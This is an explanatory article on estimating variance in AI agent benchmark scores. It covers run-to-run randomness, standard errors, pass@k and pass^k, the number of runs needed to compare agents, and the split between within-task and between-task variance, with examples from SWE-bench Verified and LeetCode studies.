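# Estimating variance and choosing the number of independent trials in AI agent evaluations

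## What a repeated run measures

An AI agent is a program built around a language model that plans, calls tools and uses the results to choose its next step until it finishes the task or stops without finishing. Developers and government institutes evaluate agents by giving them tasks, such as fixing a software bug, and recording how often they succeed. The same agent may succeed at a task on one attempt and fail on the next, so an evaluation score is an estimate with some error. Statistical methods for agent evaluation are used to estimate the size of that error and the number of repetitions needed to make it tolerable.

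A task is one problem or scenario in the evaluation, and a run (or trial) is one complete attempt at it from a fresh start, with no memory or leftover files from earlier attempts. If an agent succeeds in six of ten runs on one task, its success rate for those runs is exactly 60%. The evaluator usually wants to know the agent's true success rate, which is the rate it would show on this task over an unlimited number of runs under the same settings, and 60% is only an estimate of that. An agent with a true rate of 40% would have about a one-in-six chance of succeeding at least six times in ten runs.

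### Where chance enters

Language models generate text in tokens, each a word or part of a word. At every step the model computes a score for each token in its vocabulary, software converts the scores into probabilities, and a decoder draws one token using a pseudo-random number generator. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) traces how one draw can affect the rest of an agent's run. The program parses the generated text into an action, a tool executes the action and returns a result, and that result joins the text the model reads at the next step. Once different draws lead two runs to different actions, the model reads different text in each. Given the same customer message, a support agent may ask a clarifying question in one run, check the account in another and recommend escalation to a human in a third.

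The temperature setting controls how much the decoder favours high-scoring tokens, and at temperature 0 it always takes the top one. Identical requests can still produce different text at that setting, and *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) reports that agents' scores also varied between runs. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) traces the differences in text to how servers batch requests. A server processes many users' requests together, and the size of the batch depends on how busy the server is. Batch size affects the order in which the chip adds numbers. Because computer arithmetic rounds at each step, a different order can give a slightly different sum, which occasionally changes the top-scoring token.

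Thinking Machines sent one prompt about the physicist Richard Feynman to an open model 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different completions. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City", and further splits followed. With arithmetic routines that give the same result at any batch size, all 1,000 completions were identical. These routines were slower, taking 42 seconds instead of 26 to process 1,000 requests in a separate test on a smaller model.

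Someone who uses a model through a commercial API can't apply that fix. *HippoCamp* (2026), a benchmark for agents that work with the contents of personal computers, warns that hosted agents may remain non-deterministic even when the prompts and all visible settings are held constant.

Tools and environments also add variation. A webpage or database row can change, or a request can time out, and Hydari and Iqbal point out that fixing the random seed prevents none of this. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) reports that infrastructure configuration alone can move scores on coding benchmarks by several percentage points. The maintainers of Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks for agents, recalibrated time, processor and memory allowances for version 4.0 and saw fewer timeouts and errors than in version 3.0.

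In some tasks, the agent also talks to a customer or colleague, often simulated by a second language model. This model samples its own tokens on its own server, so an agent that opens two runs with the same message may get two different replies.

The last source is the grader, which decides whether a run succeeded. In *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025) list approximate text matching and rules for normalising numbers among the places where scoring can vary. They also list ambiguous task wording and the evaluation software's retry and timeout rules. Their experiments used a language model as judge. They did not check how consistent its verdicts were across trials, but they expected any inconsistency to have minimal effect.

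### The error of six out of ten

Score each success as 1 and each failure as 0. The average of the ten scores is 0.6, so the six successes lie 0.4 above it and the four failures 0.6 below it. The variance is the average squared distance from the mean:

$$\frac{6 \times 0.4^2 + 4 \times 0.6^2}{10} = 0.24$$

For scores of 0 and 1, the variance equals $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the success rate. The standard deviation is the square root of the variance and equals 0.49 in this example. It describes how far a single run typically falls from the average. It does not shrink as runs accumulate, because each new run is as unpredictable as the first.

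What does shrink is the standard error, the standard deviation of the estimate itself over imagined repetitions of the whole evaluation. With $T$ runs of the task,

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{T}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.24}{10}} = 0.155$$

or about 15 percentage points. This is the formula that Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives for scores of 0 and 1. Krishnamachari (2026), in *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers*, divides the squared distances by $T-1$ instead of $T$, which corrects for measuring them from the sample's own average, and that version gives 16.3 points. The difference is immaterial next to the size of the error. Halving the standard error takes four times as many runs: 40 runs bring it to 7.7 points and 1,000 runs to 1.5.

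A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated from the data by a method whose ranges would contain the true value in about 95% of repeated experiments. The usual formula is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, which gives 30% to 90% for six successes in ten runs. This formula relies on the central limit theorem, under which averages of many independent observations follow a bell curve, but ten observations are not many. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* argues that such intervals perform very poorly on small data sets and usually understate the uncertainty. For example, if the true success rate is 60%, the interval contains it only when the agent succeeds in four to eight of the ten runs, which happens 90% of the time rather than 95%. An exact calculation from the binomial distribution gives an interval of 26% to 88% for six successes in ten runs.

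Either way, the result is compatible with an agent that usually fails and with one that rarely does.

### These tasks, or tasks like them

So far the target quantity, which the score is meant to estimate, has been the success rate on one task. Most benchmarks contain many tasks, which allows two possible target quantities. In the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publication *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) distinguish benchmark accuracy, the success rate on exactly the tasks in the benchmark, from generalized accuracy, the success rate on the wider population of similar tasks. The same score can estimate both, but with a different error for each.

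Suppose an agent attempts 100 tasks once each ($N = 100$, $T = 1$) and solves 60. If it has a 60% chance of solving each task, its score on a rerun of the same tasks would vary with a standard error of $\sqrt{0.24/100}$, or 4.9 points. If it instead always solves the same 60 tasks and never the other 40, a rerun would return exactly 60 again, so the score would have no chance error as a measure of success on these tasks. As an estimate for new tasks, it would still have a standard error of 4.9 points, because a fresh draw of 100 tasks could contain more or fewer solvable ones.

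One run per task cannot distinguish these two situations. Repeated runs can, by separating variance between tasks from variance within them.

NIST's *New Report* (2026), a summary of the publication, illustrates the difference on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. The simple formula, the standard deviation across questions divided by the square root of their number, gives valid intervals for generalized accuracy but unnecessarily wide ones for benchmark accuracy. Two models can therefore differ significantly on the benchmark's questions without differing significantly on questions of that kind. Which accuracy to estimate depends on the intended use or claim. A company that will use an agent for one fixed procedure needs to know how it performs on that procedure, while a claim that an agent "can do software engineering" is about tasks outside the benchmark. Repeating a single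 task, however many times, provides almost no evidence for that broader claim.

### Errors that repetition leaves in place

Averaging over repeated runs reduces the error due to variance but not the bias, which is the gap between the target quantity and the value the average settles on.

Suppose the agent's true success rate on the task is 70%, but the grader rejects one correct solution in seven. The expected score is then 60%. After ten runs, the standard error is 15 points, large enough to hide the 10-point bias. After 1,000 runs, the interval is 57% to 63%, which is narrow but excludes the true rate. The bias is the same whether the grader always rejects the same type of solution or rejects one in seven at random, because in both cases its errors only lower the score.

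Faults of this sort are common enough to matter. In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Linderman and Re audited version 2.0 of Terminal-Bench and found defects in 28 of its 89 tasks, including over-specified instructions, inadequate automatic checks and environments that drifted after release as outside software changed. After repairs, scores across 19 agents rose by up to 12 points, nearly as much as the standard error of the ten-run example. More runs on the unrepaired tasks would not have recovered those points. The ranking of the agents barely changed (a rank correlation of 0.958), which makes sense if the defects held back most agents in similar ways. This suggests that such bias undermines claims about an agent's absolute success rate more than claims that one agent beats another.

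An influence on an agent's score adds variance if it changes from run to run, and bias if it stays the same. Fluctuating free memory on a server, for example, adds variance. A memory limit that is too low in all ten runs lowers all ten scores, and you can't detect this bias from the spread among them.

Setting the temperature to 0 to reduce variance can bias the results, and Miller advises against it unless the evaluator wants to study the agent at temperature 0. For a true-or-false question answered in a single token, always taking the more probable token turns a 60% success rate into 100%. In one of his examples, success rates at the normal temperature are spread evenly between one third and one, with an average of 67%. Setting the temperature to 0 raises the average to 75% without improving the agent.

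### What independence buys

The standard error above assumed that the ten runs were independent, meaning that no run shared with another anything that varies by chance. For $n$ independent observations, each with variance $\sigma^2$, the variance of their average is $\sigma^2/n$. If instead each pair has correlation $\rho$, every pair adds a shared term to the sum, and the variance of the average becomes

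$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar{x}) = \frac{\sigma^2}{n}\,\bigl[1 + (n-1)\rho\bigr]$$

Small positive correlations are surprisingly expensive. Suppose the evaluator launches all the runs within the same hour, and the state of an outside service in that hour gives them a correlation of 0.1. The standard error of ten runs rises from 15.5 points to 21.4. More runs in the same hour help less and less, because the variance never falls below $\rho\sigma^2$. With $\sigma^2 = 0.24$, that floor corresponds to a standard error of 15.5 points. An unlimited number of these runs is worth exactly ten independent ones. (The extreme case is an evaluator who replays one seed on a fully controlled server. All ten runs come out identical, the measured variance is zero, and the evaluator has one observation.)

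Krishnamachari describes the corresponding mistake in network simulation, called pseudoreplication. A researcher simulates a million data packets in a single run and computes a tiny standard error from a sample size of one million. But the packets all share one network layout and one random seed, so the researcher has observed one experimental unit a million times. He recommends reducing each independent run to one number and calculating the standard error from those numbers.

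Something similar happens when questions come in groups. For DROP, a reading-comprehension benchmark with several questions about each passage, Miller found a standard error of 0.44 when he treated the questions as independent and 1.34 when he allowed for the shared passages. The variance was about nine times as large, so the questions provided only as much information as about a ninth as many independent ones.

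Whether runs are independent also depends on what is being estimated. Repeated runs of one task can be independent evidence about that task, but they share its difficulty, so they are correlated as evidence about tasks in general. Mustahsan and colleagues give a formula for the standard error that divides by the total number of runs across all tasks. Miller rejects this pooling when the aim is to generalise to new questions, and the intervals that Mustahsan and colleagues report do not follow the formula either. They ran GPT-5 with web search 64 times on each of 50 questions from FRAMES, a benchmark whose questions require facts from several documents, and obtained 77.3% with an interval of 69% to 86%. Pooling all 3,200 runs would have given an interval about a sixth as wide.

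Anyone planning an evaluation, from a coding benchmark to a safety test, faces the same three questions: how large the variance is, what counts as an independent observation, and how many observations are enough to support the claim.

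## Ten runs of a coding benchmark

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real issues from open-source Python projects. An agent edits the project's code, and automated tests check whether the edit resolves the issue. Most published scores come from a single run per task. To find out how far such a score can be off, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus of KTH Royal Institute of Technology ran the whole benchmark ten times in each of twelve configurations for their paper *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (February 2026).

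They used three open-weight models. Qwen3-32B is a medium-sized general model, DeepSWE-preview is a version of it fine-tuned for coding, and Devstral-2 is a larger coding model from Mistral. Each model ran in two scaffolds, the programs that give a model its tools and feed the results back to it. The researchers wrote nano-agent, a minimal scaffold, for their own experiments. The other, R2E-Gym, has more features, and DeepSWE-preview's developers had used it in training. The researchers tested each pair of model and scaffold at the model developers' suggested temperature and at temperature 0, which gave twelve configurations. With ten runs on each of 500 tasks, this made 60,000 runs in total.

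### The spread of the scores

A benchmark run consists of one run of each of the 500 tasks, and its score is the percentage of tasks solved. The run-to-run standard deviation, σ, is the standard deviation of that score across benchmark runs with identical settings. The table shows the average score and σ over ten benchmark runs, in percentage points.

| Model | Scaffold | Suggested temperature | Temperature 0 |
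|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | nano-agent | 16.4 ± 0.7 | 16.4 ± 1.2 |
| Qwen3-32B | R2E-Gym | 23.9 ± 1.4 | 22.3 ± 1.8 |
| DeepSWE-preview | nano-agent | 31.4 ± 1.0 | 20.4 ± 1.0 |
| DeepSWE-preview | R2E-Gym | 34.4 ± 1.5 | 19.2 ± 1.5 |
| Devstral-2 | nano-agent | 63.5 ± 1.1 | 63.8 ± 1.6 |
| Devstral-2 | R2E-Gym | 34.9 ± 1.5 | 35.4 ± 1.7 |

The gap between the best and worst of the ten scores ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 points across configurations. It was widest for Devstral-2 in nano-agent at temperature 0, where scores ranged from 60.6% to 66.6%. This gap tends to grow with the number of runs, so σ is the better number to use for other designs. At the median σ of 1.5 points, two benchmark runs of the same unchanged agent differ by more than 2 points about a third of the time. A 2-point gain from a single rerun after changing an agent is therefore weak evidence that the change helped.

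At temperature 0, σ was between 1.0 and 1.8 points. It was no lower than at the suggested temperature in any of the six configurations and was higher in four, though with only ten scores for each σ, none of those increases is statistically significant on its own. Temperature 0 also lowered DeepSWE-preview's average score by 11 points in nano-agent and by 15 in R2E-Gym.

OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores in February 2026, after an audit of 138 problems found material faults in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of them (Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues, 2026, *ExpertCrowd-SWE*). These faults don't invalidate the variance result, because all ten runs used the same tests. The exact value of σ might change on a repaired benchmark, because a task whose tests reject every solution adds nothing to σ, and fixing its tests could change that.

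### Where runs diverge

The text of two runs usually differs almost from the start. For DeepSWE-preview in nano-agent, the first differing token was at median position 5 at temperature 1.0, about 0.5% of the way through the run, and at 56 at temperature 0. For Qwen3-32B, the median was 9 at temperature 1.0 and 32 at temperature 0.

Bjarnason and colleagues follow one pair of Qwen3-32B runs at temperature 0, on a task that required adding a method to the Paginator class in Django, a web framework. The runs were identical for the first 93 tokens. Then one continued with "Let me search for the Paginator class" and the other with "Let me check the Django source code". The first run searched a single file and put the new method in the wrong place, which broke the file's syntax. The second searched a whole directory, found the right place and passed.

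This is a hand-picked case, and most early differences in wording must matter less. Devstral-2's runs also diverged early, yet in nano-agent it solved about half the tasks in five out of five runs. The researchers expect the effect to grow with task length, which is plausible, but they leave testing this to future work.

### Any of five, all of five

With repeated runs, two further measures show how consistently an agent solves the same tasks. pass@k is the probability that at least one of k runs of a task succeeds, and pass^k is the probability that all k succeed. If the agent solved task $i$ in $c_i$ of $T$ runs, the estimates over $N$ tasks are

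$$\text{pass@}k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[1-\frac{\binom{T-c_i}{k}}{\binom{T}{k}}\right] \qquad \text{pass}^{\wedge}k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{\binom{c_i}{k}}{\binom{T}{k}}$$

where $\binom{a}{b}$ is the number of ways to choose $b$ items from $a$. Take one task with six successes in ten runs, and $k = 2$. There are 45 ways to pick two of the ten runs. Both runs succeed in 15 of these pairs and both fail in 6, so pass^2 is 15/45, or 33%, and pass@2 is 39/45, or 87%. Simply squaring the observed 60% would give 36% for pass^2. On average that overshoots, since squaring adds more to an estimate that is too high than it takes from one that is equally far too low. Counting pairs avoids this bias.

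For DeepSWE-preview in R2E-Gym at its suggested temperature, pass@1 was 34.4%, pass@5 was 52.9% and pass^5 was 15.5%. If every task had the same 34.4% chance of success on each run, pass@5 would be 88% and pass^5 only 0.5%. If each task's outcome were fixed, both would equal 34.4%. The measured scores are well between these extremes, so the tasks differ a lot in difficulty, but many outcomes still vary between runs. In a typical set of five runs, about 37% of tasks (52.9 minus 15.5) have both a success and a failure.

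Devstral-2 in nano-agent was steadier. It solved 63.5% of tasks in a single run, 76.2% in at least one of five runs and 49.1% in all five. The largest gain from retrying was 24.9 points between pass@1 and pass@5, for Devstral-2 in R2E-Gym at temperature 0, even though that setting is meant to remove randomness.

*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* describes pass@k and pass^k as optimistic and pessimistic bounds, but I prefer to treat them as measures for different users. A developer who can check solutions reliably can run the agent five times and keep a solution that works, so pass@5 applies. Pass^5 applies when an agent must get the same job right every time without supervision.

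The ranking of two models can reverse depending on whether they are scored on success in at least one run or in every run. Vrdoljak and colleagues gave seven current models five runs on each of 100 programming tasks written by engineers from the freelance network Toptal. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 earned full credit at least once on 47 tasks and all five times on 9. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra earned full credit at least once on 36 tasks and all five times on 15.

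### How many benchmark runs a comparison needs

Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether agent B beats agent A on these 500 tasks, and runs each agent on the benchmark $n$ times. Each agent's average score has variance $\sigma^2/n$. The two averages are independent, so the variance of their difference is the sum of their variances, $2\sigma^2/n$, and the standard error of the difference is $\sigma\sqrt{2/n}$.

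The evaluator declares a difference significant at level α if it exceeds $z_{\alpha/2}$ standard errors. For the usual 5% level, $z_{\alpha/2} = 1.96$. Power is the probability of detecting a difference of a stated size δ when it exists. If the true difference is δ, the observed one varies around δ, and it clears the threshold with 80% probability when δ lies a further 0.84 standard errors above it. Writing that 0.84 as $z_{\text{power}}$ gives

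$$\delta = (z_{\alpha/2}+z_{\text{power}})\,\sigma\sqrt{\frac{2}{n}} \quad\Rightarrow\quad n = \frac{2\,(z_{\alpha/2}+z_{\text{power}})^2\,\sigma^2}{\delta^2}$$

With these values, $2 \times (1.96 + 0.84)^2$ is about 15.7. At σ = 1.5 points, a 2-point gain needs

$$n = \frac{15.7 \times 1.5^2}{2^2} = 8.8$$

which rounds up to 9 benchmark runs per agent. A 1-point gain needs 35.3, or 36. Halving the difference quadruples the cost, and for an agent with a σ of 0.7, the lowest in the table, a 1-point gain needs only 8 runs. Raising the power to 95% takes the 2-point comparison from 9 runs to 15. In the other direction, a single benchmark run of each agent at σ = 1.5 can reliably detect only differences of about 6 points.

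The formula treats σ as known. An evaluator who estimates σ from the same runs has to use a slightly stricter threshold, which raises a requirement of 9 runs to 10. The correction is much bigger for small $n$, and σ can't be estimated from one run per agent. When the formula gives one or two runs, that number is therefore valid only if σ comes from earlier data. The formula also assumes that scores follow a bell curve. Eleven of the twelve configurations passed a standard check for this, but with ten scores per configuration, the check would detect only large departures.

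### How well ten scores determine σ

Later work quotes the figures of 9 and 36 runs. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) quotes them but instead repeats a single task 52 times per agent. The figures of 9 and 36 both depend on σ = 1.5, and *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns that the published spread is "not a universal constant" and advises evaluators to measure their own.

Ten scores give only a rough estimate of σ. The relative error of a standard deviation estimated from $n$ scores is roughly $1/\sqrt{2(n-1)}$, or 24% for ten scores. If ten scores give σ = 1.5, the 95% confidence interval runs from 1.0 to 2.7. Over that interval, the number of runs the formula gives for detecting a 1-point gain ranges from 17 to 118. The low σ of 0.7 is especially suspect because it is the smallest of twelve noisy estimates. At temperature 0, the same model and scaffold had the same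 average score but a σ of 1.2, which would require 23 runs instead of 8.

With three runs, the relative error of the estimated standard deviation is about 50%. *EvoWeb* (2026), a benchmark in which coding agents handle successive change requests on 32 web applications, ran several commercial models three times each. It calls Claude Fable 5 the most stable, with a standard deviation of 0.004 against about 0.025 for two other models. Two equally variable models would still produce a sixfold difference, or a larger one, about 5% of the time. *EvoWeb* describes these standard deviations as coarse estimates.

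There is a much better way to use the same data. The score of a benchmark run is an average over $N$ tasks. If chance acts separately on each task, its variance is

$$\sigma^2 = \frac{\sigma_w^2}{N}$$

where $\sigma_w^2$ is the within-task variance, the average variance of outcomes when an agent repeats the same task. To estimate it, compute the variance of the $T$ outcomes for each task, dividing by $T-1$, and average over the tasks. The standard deviation of ten scores uses ten numbers, while the pooled estimate draws on all 5,000 outcomes.

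Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, simulated 100 tasks with five coin-flip outcomes each and estimated $\sigma^2$ both ways. The estimate from whole-run scores had about 500 times the variance of the pooled estimate. Coin flips favour pooling the most, but with 500 tasks, ten runs and σ near 1.5, the relative error of the pooled σ would still be below 2%, compared with 24% for the σ estimated from whole-run scores.

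The pooled estimate assumes that tasks vary independently. If a slow server lowers the score on every task in one run, the pooled estimate misses that shared effect, while the spread of whole-run scores includes it. It makes sense to compute both and to look for a shared cause if the whole-run figure is clearly larger.

Vrdoljak and colleagues used Claude Fable 5.1's five benchmark scores to calculate an interval of ±0.4 points for run-to-run noise, the narrowest among their seven models. Yet Fable's results on individual tasks varied the most, with an average within-task standard deviation of 16.9 points. The researchers explain that this variability averages out across tasks, but averaging over 100 tasks only divides 16.9 by 10, which leaves a σ of 1.7 and an interval of about ±1.5 for the mean of five runs. The five scores probably fell close together by chance.

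Someone planning a first evaluation may have no repeated runs. Wang found that per-task success rates follow a similar distribution in many benchmarks, under which an agent with average success rate $p$ has a within-task variance of about $p(1-p)/2$. For the twelve KTH configurations, with 500 tasks, this formula predicts a σ between 1.2 and 1.5 points, and all twelve measured values are within sampling error of the predictions. The formula gives a decent starting guess until repeated runs are available.

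### Comparing two agents on the same tasks

Everything in the power calculation concerned these 500 tasks. A claim about coding issues in general has to allow for the choice of tasks too, and here it helps that both agents attempted the same ones. A paired comparison takes the difference between the agents on each task and then averages the differences. Following Miller, and with $T$ runs per task for both agents, the variance of the result is

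$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar{A}-\bar{B}) = \frac{1}{N}\left[\omega^2 + \frac{\sigma_{w,A}^2 + \sigma_{w,B}^2}{T}\right]$$

Here $\omega^2$ is the variance across tasks of the difference between the agents' true success rates. An unpaired analysis replaces $\omega^2$ with the sum of the two agents' between-task variances, as if each agent had been tested on its own random sample of tasks. Pairing removes the part of task difficulty that the agents share. It doesn't change the second term, because A's luck on a run is independent of B's.

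For a rough idea of the sizes, suppose that each agent solves about a third of 500 tasks, that within-task and between-task variance are both 0.1125 (which corresponds to σ = 1.5), and that the agents' true success rates have a correlation of 0.8 across tasks. The standard error of the difference, in points, is then:

| Target quantity and analysis | 1 run per task | 10 runs | Unlimited runs |
|---|---|---|---|
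| Tasks of this kind, unpaired | 3.0 | 2.2 | 2.1 |
| Tasks of this kind, paired | 2.3 | 1.2 | 0.9 |
| These 500 tasks only | 2.1 | 0.7 | 0 |

For claims about tasks of this kind in general, pairing and repeated runs work best together. Ten runs analysed without pairing are barely better than one run analysed with it. Pairing doesn't help when the claim is only about these 500 tasks, because the choice of tasks then adds no error. Nine runs are enough to detect a 2-point gain on these 500 tasks, but not to establish a 2-point gain on tasks of this kind. Under these assumptions, even unlimited runs on the 500 tasks would reliably detect only gains of 2.7 points or more. Detecting a 2-point gain with ten runs per task would take about 1,320 tasks.

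How much each remedy helps depends on how similar the agents are. Vrdoljak and colleagues report a correlation of only 0.42 between the task scores of Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, which often have difficulty with different tasks. Pairing narrows the 95% interval for the difference from about ±7.2 points to about ±5.5, which still leaves Opus's 3.6-point lead inconclusive. After five runs per task, most of the remaining error comes from the choice of tasks, so more runs would hardly help.

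Wang describes the opposite case, in which two variants of a coding model trained from the same starting point were tested on SWE-bench Verified. The standard error from the choice of tasks was about a sixth of the standard error from random variation between runs. Averaging 36 runs per task would cut the total standard error to about a quarter of its single-run value. A developer testing small changes to one agent usually faces this case, where repeating tasks reduces the error more than adding new ones.

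The public leaderboard for SWE-bench Verified has one run per submission, so two agents can be compared task by task, but their results can't be averaged over repeated runs. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Have Converged*, compared each of the top thirty submissions with the next one down. They used McNemar's test, which uses only the tasks that exactly one of the two agents solved. If the agents are equally good, each is equally likely to be the one that solved any such task.

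None of the 29 neighbouring pairs differed significantly. In the median pair, the two agents disagreed on 61 tasks, but their totals differed by only one. With 61 disagreements, the totals would have to differ by about 15 tasks, or 3 points, to reach significance. Even the disagreements may be mostly run-to-run variation, because two benchmark runs of a single agent with a σ of 1.1 points, the value for Devstral-2 in nano-agent, would also disagree on about 61 of the 500 tasks.

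## Sixteen models, 99 programming problems, five runs each

An evaluator who can run an agent 500 times could give it 500 tasks once each or 100 tasks five times each. For a claim about tasks in general, the better choice depends on how much outcomes vary between tasks and how much they vary between runs of the same task. In *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026), Zhou, Wen and colleagues measured both kinds of variation for 16 language models on 99 recent problems from LeetCode, a website of programming exercises.

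Each model wrote a Python solution to each problem in a single turn, without working as an agent, and LeetCode's judge accepted or rejected it. Every model attempted every problem five times under each of two prompts, at temperature 0.3, for a total of 15,840 judged runs. The figures below come from the more detailed prompt. The medians cover 14 of the models, because the output limit for the other two differed between halves of the benchmark.

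### Two variances in one score

Let $p_i$ be a model's true success rate on task $i$. Across all tasks of the kind, these rates have a mean $\mu$ and a variance $\sigma_b^2$, the between-task variance. The observed rate over $T$ runs, $\hat{p}_i$, varies around $p_i$ with variance $p_i(1-p_i)/T$. The average of $p_i(1-p_i)$ over tasks is the within-task variance, $\sigma_w^2$. By the law of total variance the two sources add up, so the observed rate on a randomly chosen task has variance $\sigma_b^2 + \sigma_w^2/T$. The average over $N$ independently chosen tasks has variance

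$$\mathrm{Var} = \frac{\sigma_b^2}{N} + \frac{\sigma_w^2}{NT}$$

Adding tasks shrinks both terms, while adding runs per task shrinks only the second. Miller gives this result for language-model evaluations in general, and *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026) derives it step by step for agents. If the claim concerns only these $N$ tasks, the first term drops out.

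For outcomes of 0 and 1, the previous section's estimate of the within-task variance becomes

$$\hat{\sigma}_w^2 = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{T}{T-1}\,\hat{p}_i(1-\hat{p}_i)$$

A task with three successes in five runs contributes 1.25 × 0.24, or 0.30. A task with five successes or none contributes nothing.

The between-task part needs a correction, because tasks with identical true rates still show different observed rates. If every task had a true rate of 50%, the observed rates over five runs would have a variance of 0.25/5, or 0.05, with no difference in difficulty behind it. Subtracting the expected size of this effect gives an unbiased estimate:

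$$\hat{\sigma}_b^2 = s^2(\hat{p}) - \frac{\hat{\sigma}_w^2}{T}$$

where $s^2(\hat{p})$ is the variance of the observed rates across tasks.

OpenAI's GPT-4.1, for example, solved 59.6% of the LeetCode problems, with $\hat{\sigma}_w^2 = 0.0545$ and $\hat{\sigma}_b^2 = 0.1883$. The variance of its score is therefore

$$\frac{0.1883}{99} + \frac{0.0545}{99 \times 5} = 0.00190 + 0.00011$$

The standard error is 4.5 points when generalizing to other problems of this kind. It is 1.0 point for these 99 problems alone, because only the second term applies.

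An evaluator who only wants the error for new tasks doesn't need to separate the two variance terms, because $s^2(\hat{p})/N$ estimates their sum at any $T$, even with a single run per task. Estimating the error for the fixed set of tasks requires at least two runs per task.

### One interval that is wrong in both directions

Pooling GPT-4.1's 495 runs as if they were independent observations gives a standard error of $\sqrt{0.596 \times 0.404/495}$, or 2.2 points, which is half the correct value for new problems and twice the correct value for the fixed set. Across models, Zhou and colleagues found that the pooled 95% interval was a median of 2.05 times too narrow for new problems and 1.96 times too wide for these 99. In their simulations, the pooled interval contained the true success rate on the wider population of problems only 60% to 72% of the time.

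Both errors follow from one number, the intraclass correlation, which is the share of the total variance that lies between tasks:

$$\rho = \frac{\sigma_b^2}{\sigma_b^2 + \sigma_w^2}$$

$\rho$ is also the correlation between two runs of the same randomly chosen task, because the runs share only the task's difficulty. By the earlier formula for correlated observations, the true variance of the score is $1 + (T-1)\rho$ times the pooled one, a factor called the design effect. The median $\rho$ was 0.744, which gives a design effect of 3.98 for five runs, so the pooled interval should be about 2.0 times too narrow. For the fixed set of problems, the pooled interval is too wide by a factor of $1/\sqrt{1-\rho}$, also about 2.0.

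The effective sample size is the number of independent observations that would give the same standard error. It equals the number of runs divided by the design effect, which here is 495/3.98, or about 124. Running every problem five times instead of once therefore reduced the standard error about as much as adding 25 problems would have.

Pooling runs across tasks understates the standard error more as the number of runs per task grows. Milletarì and Kundu simulated 20 runs on each of 20 tasks, with true success rates drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The standard error was 7.3 points when they kept the runs grouped by task and 2.5 when they pooled them. With 100 runs per task, the pooled figure shrank further, although there were still only 20 tasks.

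With the correct intervals, 12 of the 15 pairs of neighbouring models on the leaderboard could not be separated at the 95% level. Zhou and colleagues compared each pair with a paired bootstrap, which simulates repetitions of the evaluation from its own data. They drew 99 problems at random with replacement, using the same draw for every model, then redrew five runs within each problem and recomputed the scores. They repeated this 2,000 times. The three pairs that could be separated differed by about 7 to 8 points, and none of the other 12 differed by more than 5.5. Gemini 3.1 Pro came first with 86.7%, but it ranked first in only 57% of the redraws.

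This result is about problems of this kind in general. With the published within-task variances, one can also test which model does better on these 99 problems specifically. Nine of the 15 pairs differ significantly on that test, one of them barely.

*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, by Bowyer and colleagues (2025), warns against bell-curve intervals for benchmarks with fewer than a few hundred data points. In Zhou and colleagues' simulations with 99 problems, however, using the bell curve caused only a small error, far smaller than the error from ignoring that runs were grouped by problem. Bell-curve intervals that accounted for the grouping contained the true rate 92.7% to 94.9% of the time.

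### The limit on repetition

Suppose the evaluator repeats the same tasks forever. The second term of the variance vanishes and the first stays, so the variance falls, relative to a single run per task, by at most a factor of

$$\frac{\sigma_b^2 + \sigma_w^2}{\sigma_b^2} = 1 + \frac{\sigma_w^2}{\sigma_b^2} = \frac{1}{\rho}$$

The median limit across models was 1.34. At that value, unlimited runs of the 99 problems give as precise an estimate as one run each of 133 problems, with a confidence interval 14% narrower than one run of each of the 99 would give. The limit ranged from 1.05 for Qwen-Turbo to 1.71 for Gemini 3 Flash, where the interval could narrow by 23%.

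This is because most problems were either easy or too hard for a given model. On average, a model's five runs all succeeded or all failed on about 80% of the problems, leaving no variation between those runs to average out. Changing the prompt made little difference. The median limit with the shorter prompt was 1.29.

Zhou and colleagues caution against generalizing too far from these numbers. Temperature 0.3 is low for this kind of experiment, and a higher setting would probably raise the within-task variance. A benchmark with more problems of medium difficulty would also have a higher limit. However, some of the measured within-task variance isn't due to the model, because about 8% of runs failed on time or memory and the judge's timing can differ between submissions of identical code.

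### Do agents gain more from repeats?

Mustahsan and colleagues ran their 64 repetitions on both GAIA and FRAMES. GAIA is a set of questions, at three levels of difficulty, that require AI assistants to reason, search the web and use other tools. The intraclass correlation ranged from 0.50 to 0.74 on FRAMES and from 0.304 to 0.774 on GAIA, which puts the limit on repetition between 1.3 and 3.3. The lowest correlation was for GPT-4o with web search on the hardest GAIA level, where it answered 6.6% of questions correctly.

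Even there, once each question has been run several times, the uncertainty depends mostly on the number of questions. The hardest level has only 26. After 64 runs of each, GPT-5's success rate was 44.2%, with an interval of 28% to 60%. Nearly all of that uncertainty comes from the choice of questions. By the variance formula, infinitely many further runs would narrow the interval by less than 1%, while halving its width would take about 104 questions.

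Miller's objection already rules out the same paper's pooled standard-error formula, $\sqrt{\hat{\mu}(1-\hat{\mu})/(NT)}$, for new questions. The formula also contradicts the paper's own variance decomposition, which is identical to the one above. As $T$ grows, the formula falls to zero, but the variance in the decomposition never falls below $\sigma_b^2/N$. The two agree only if every task is equally hard.

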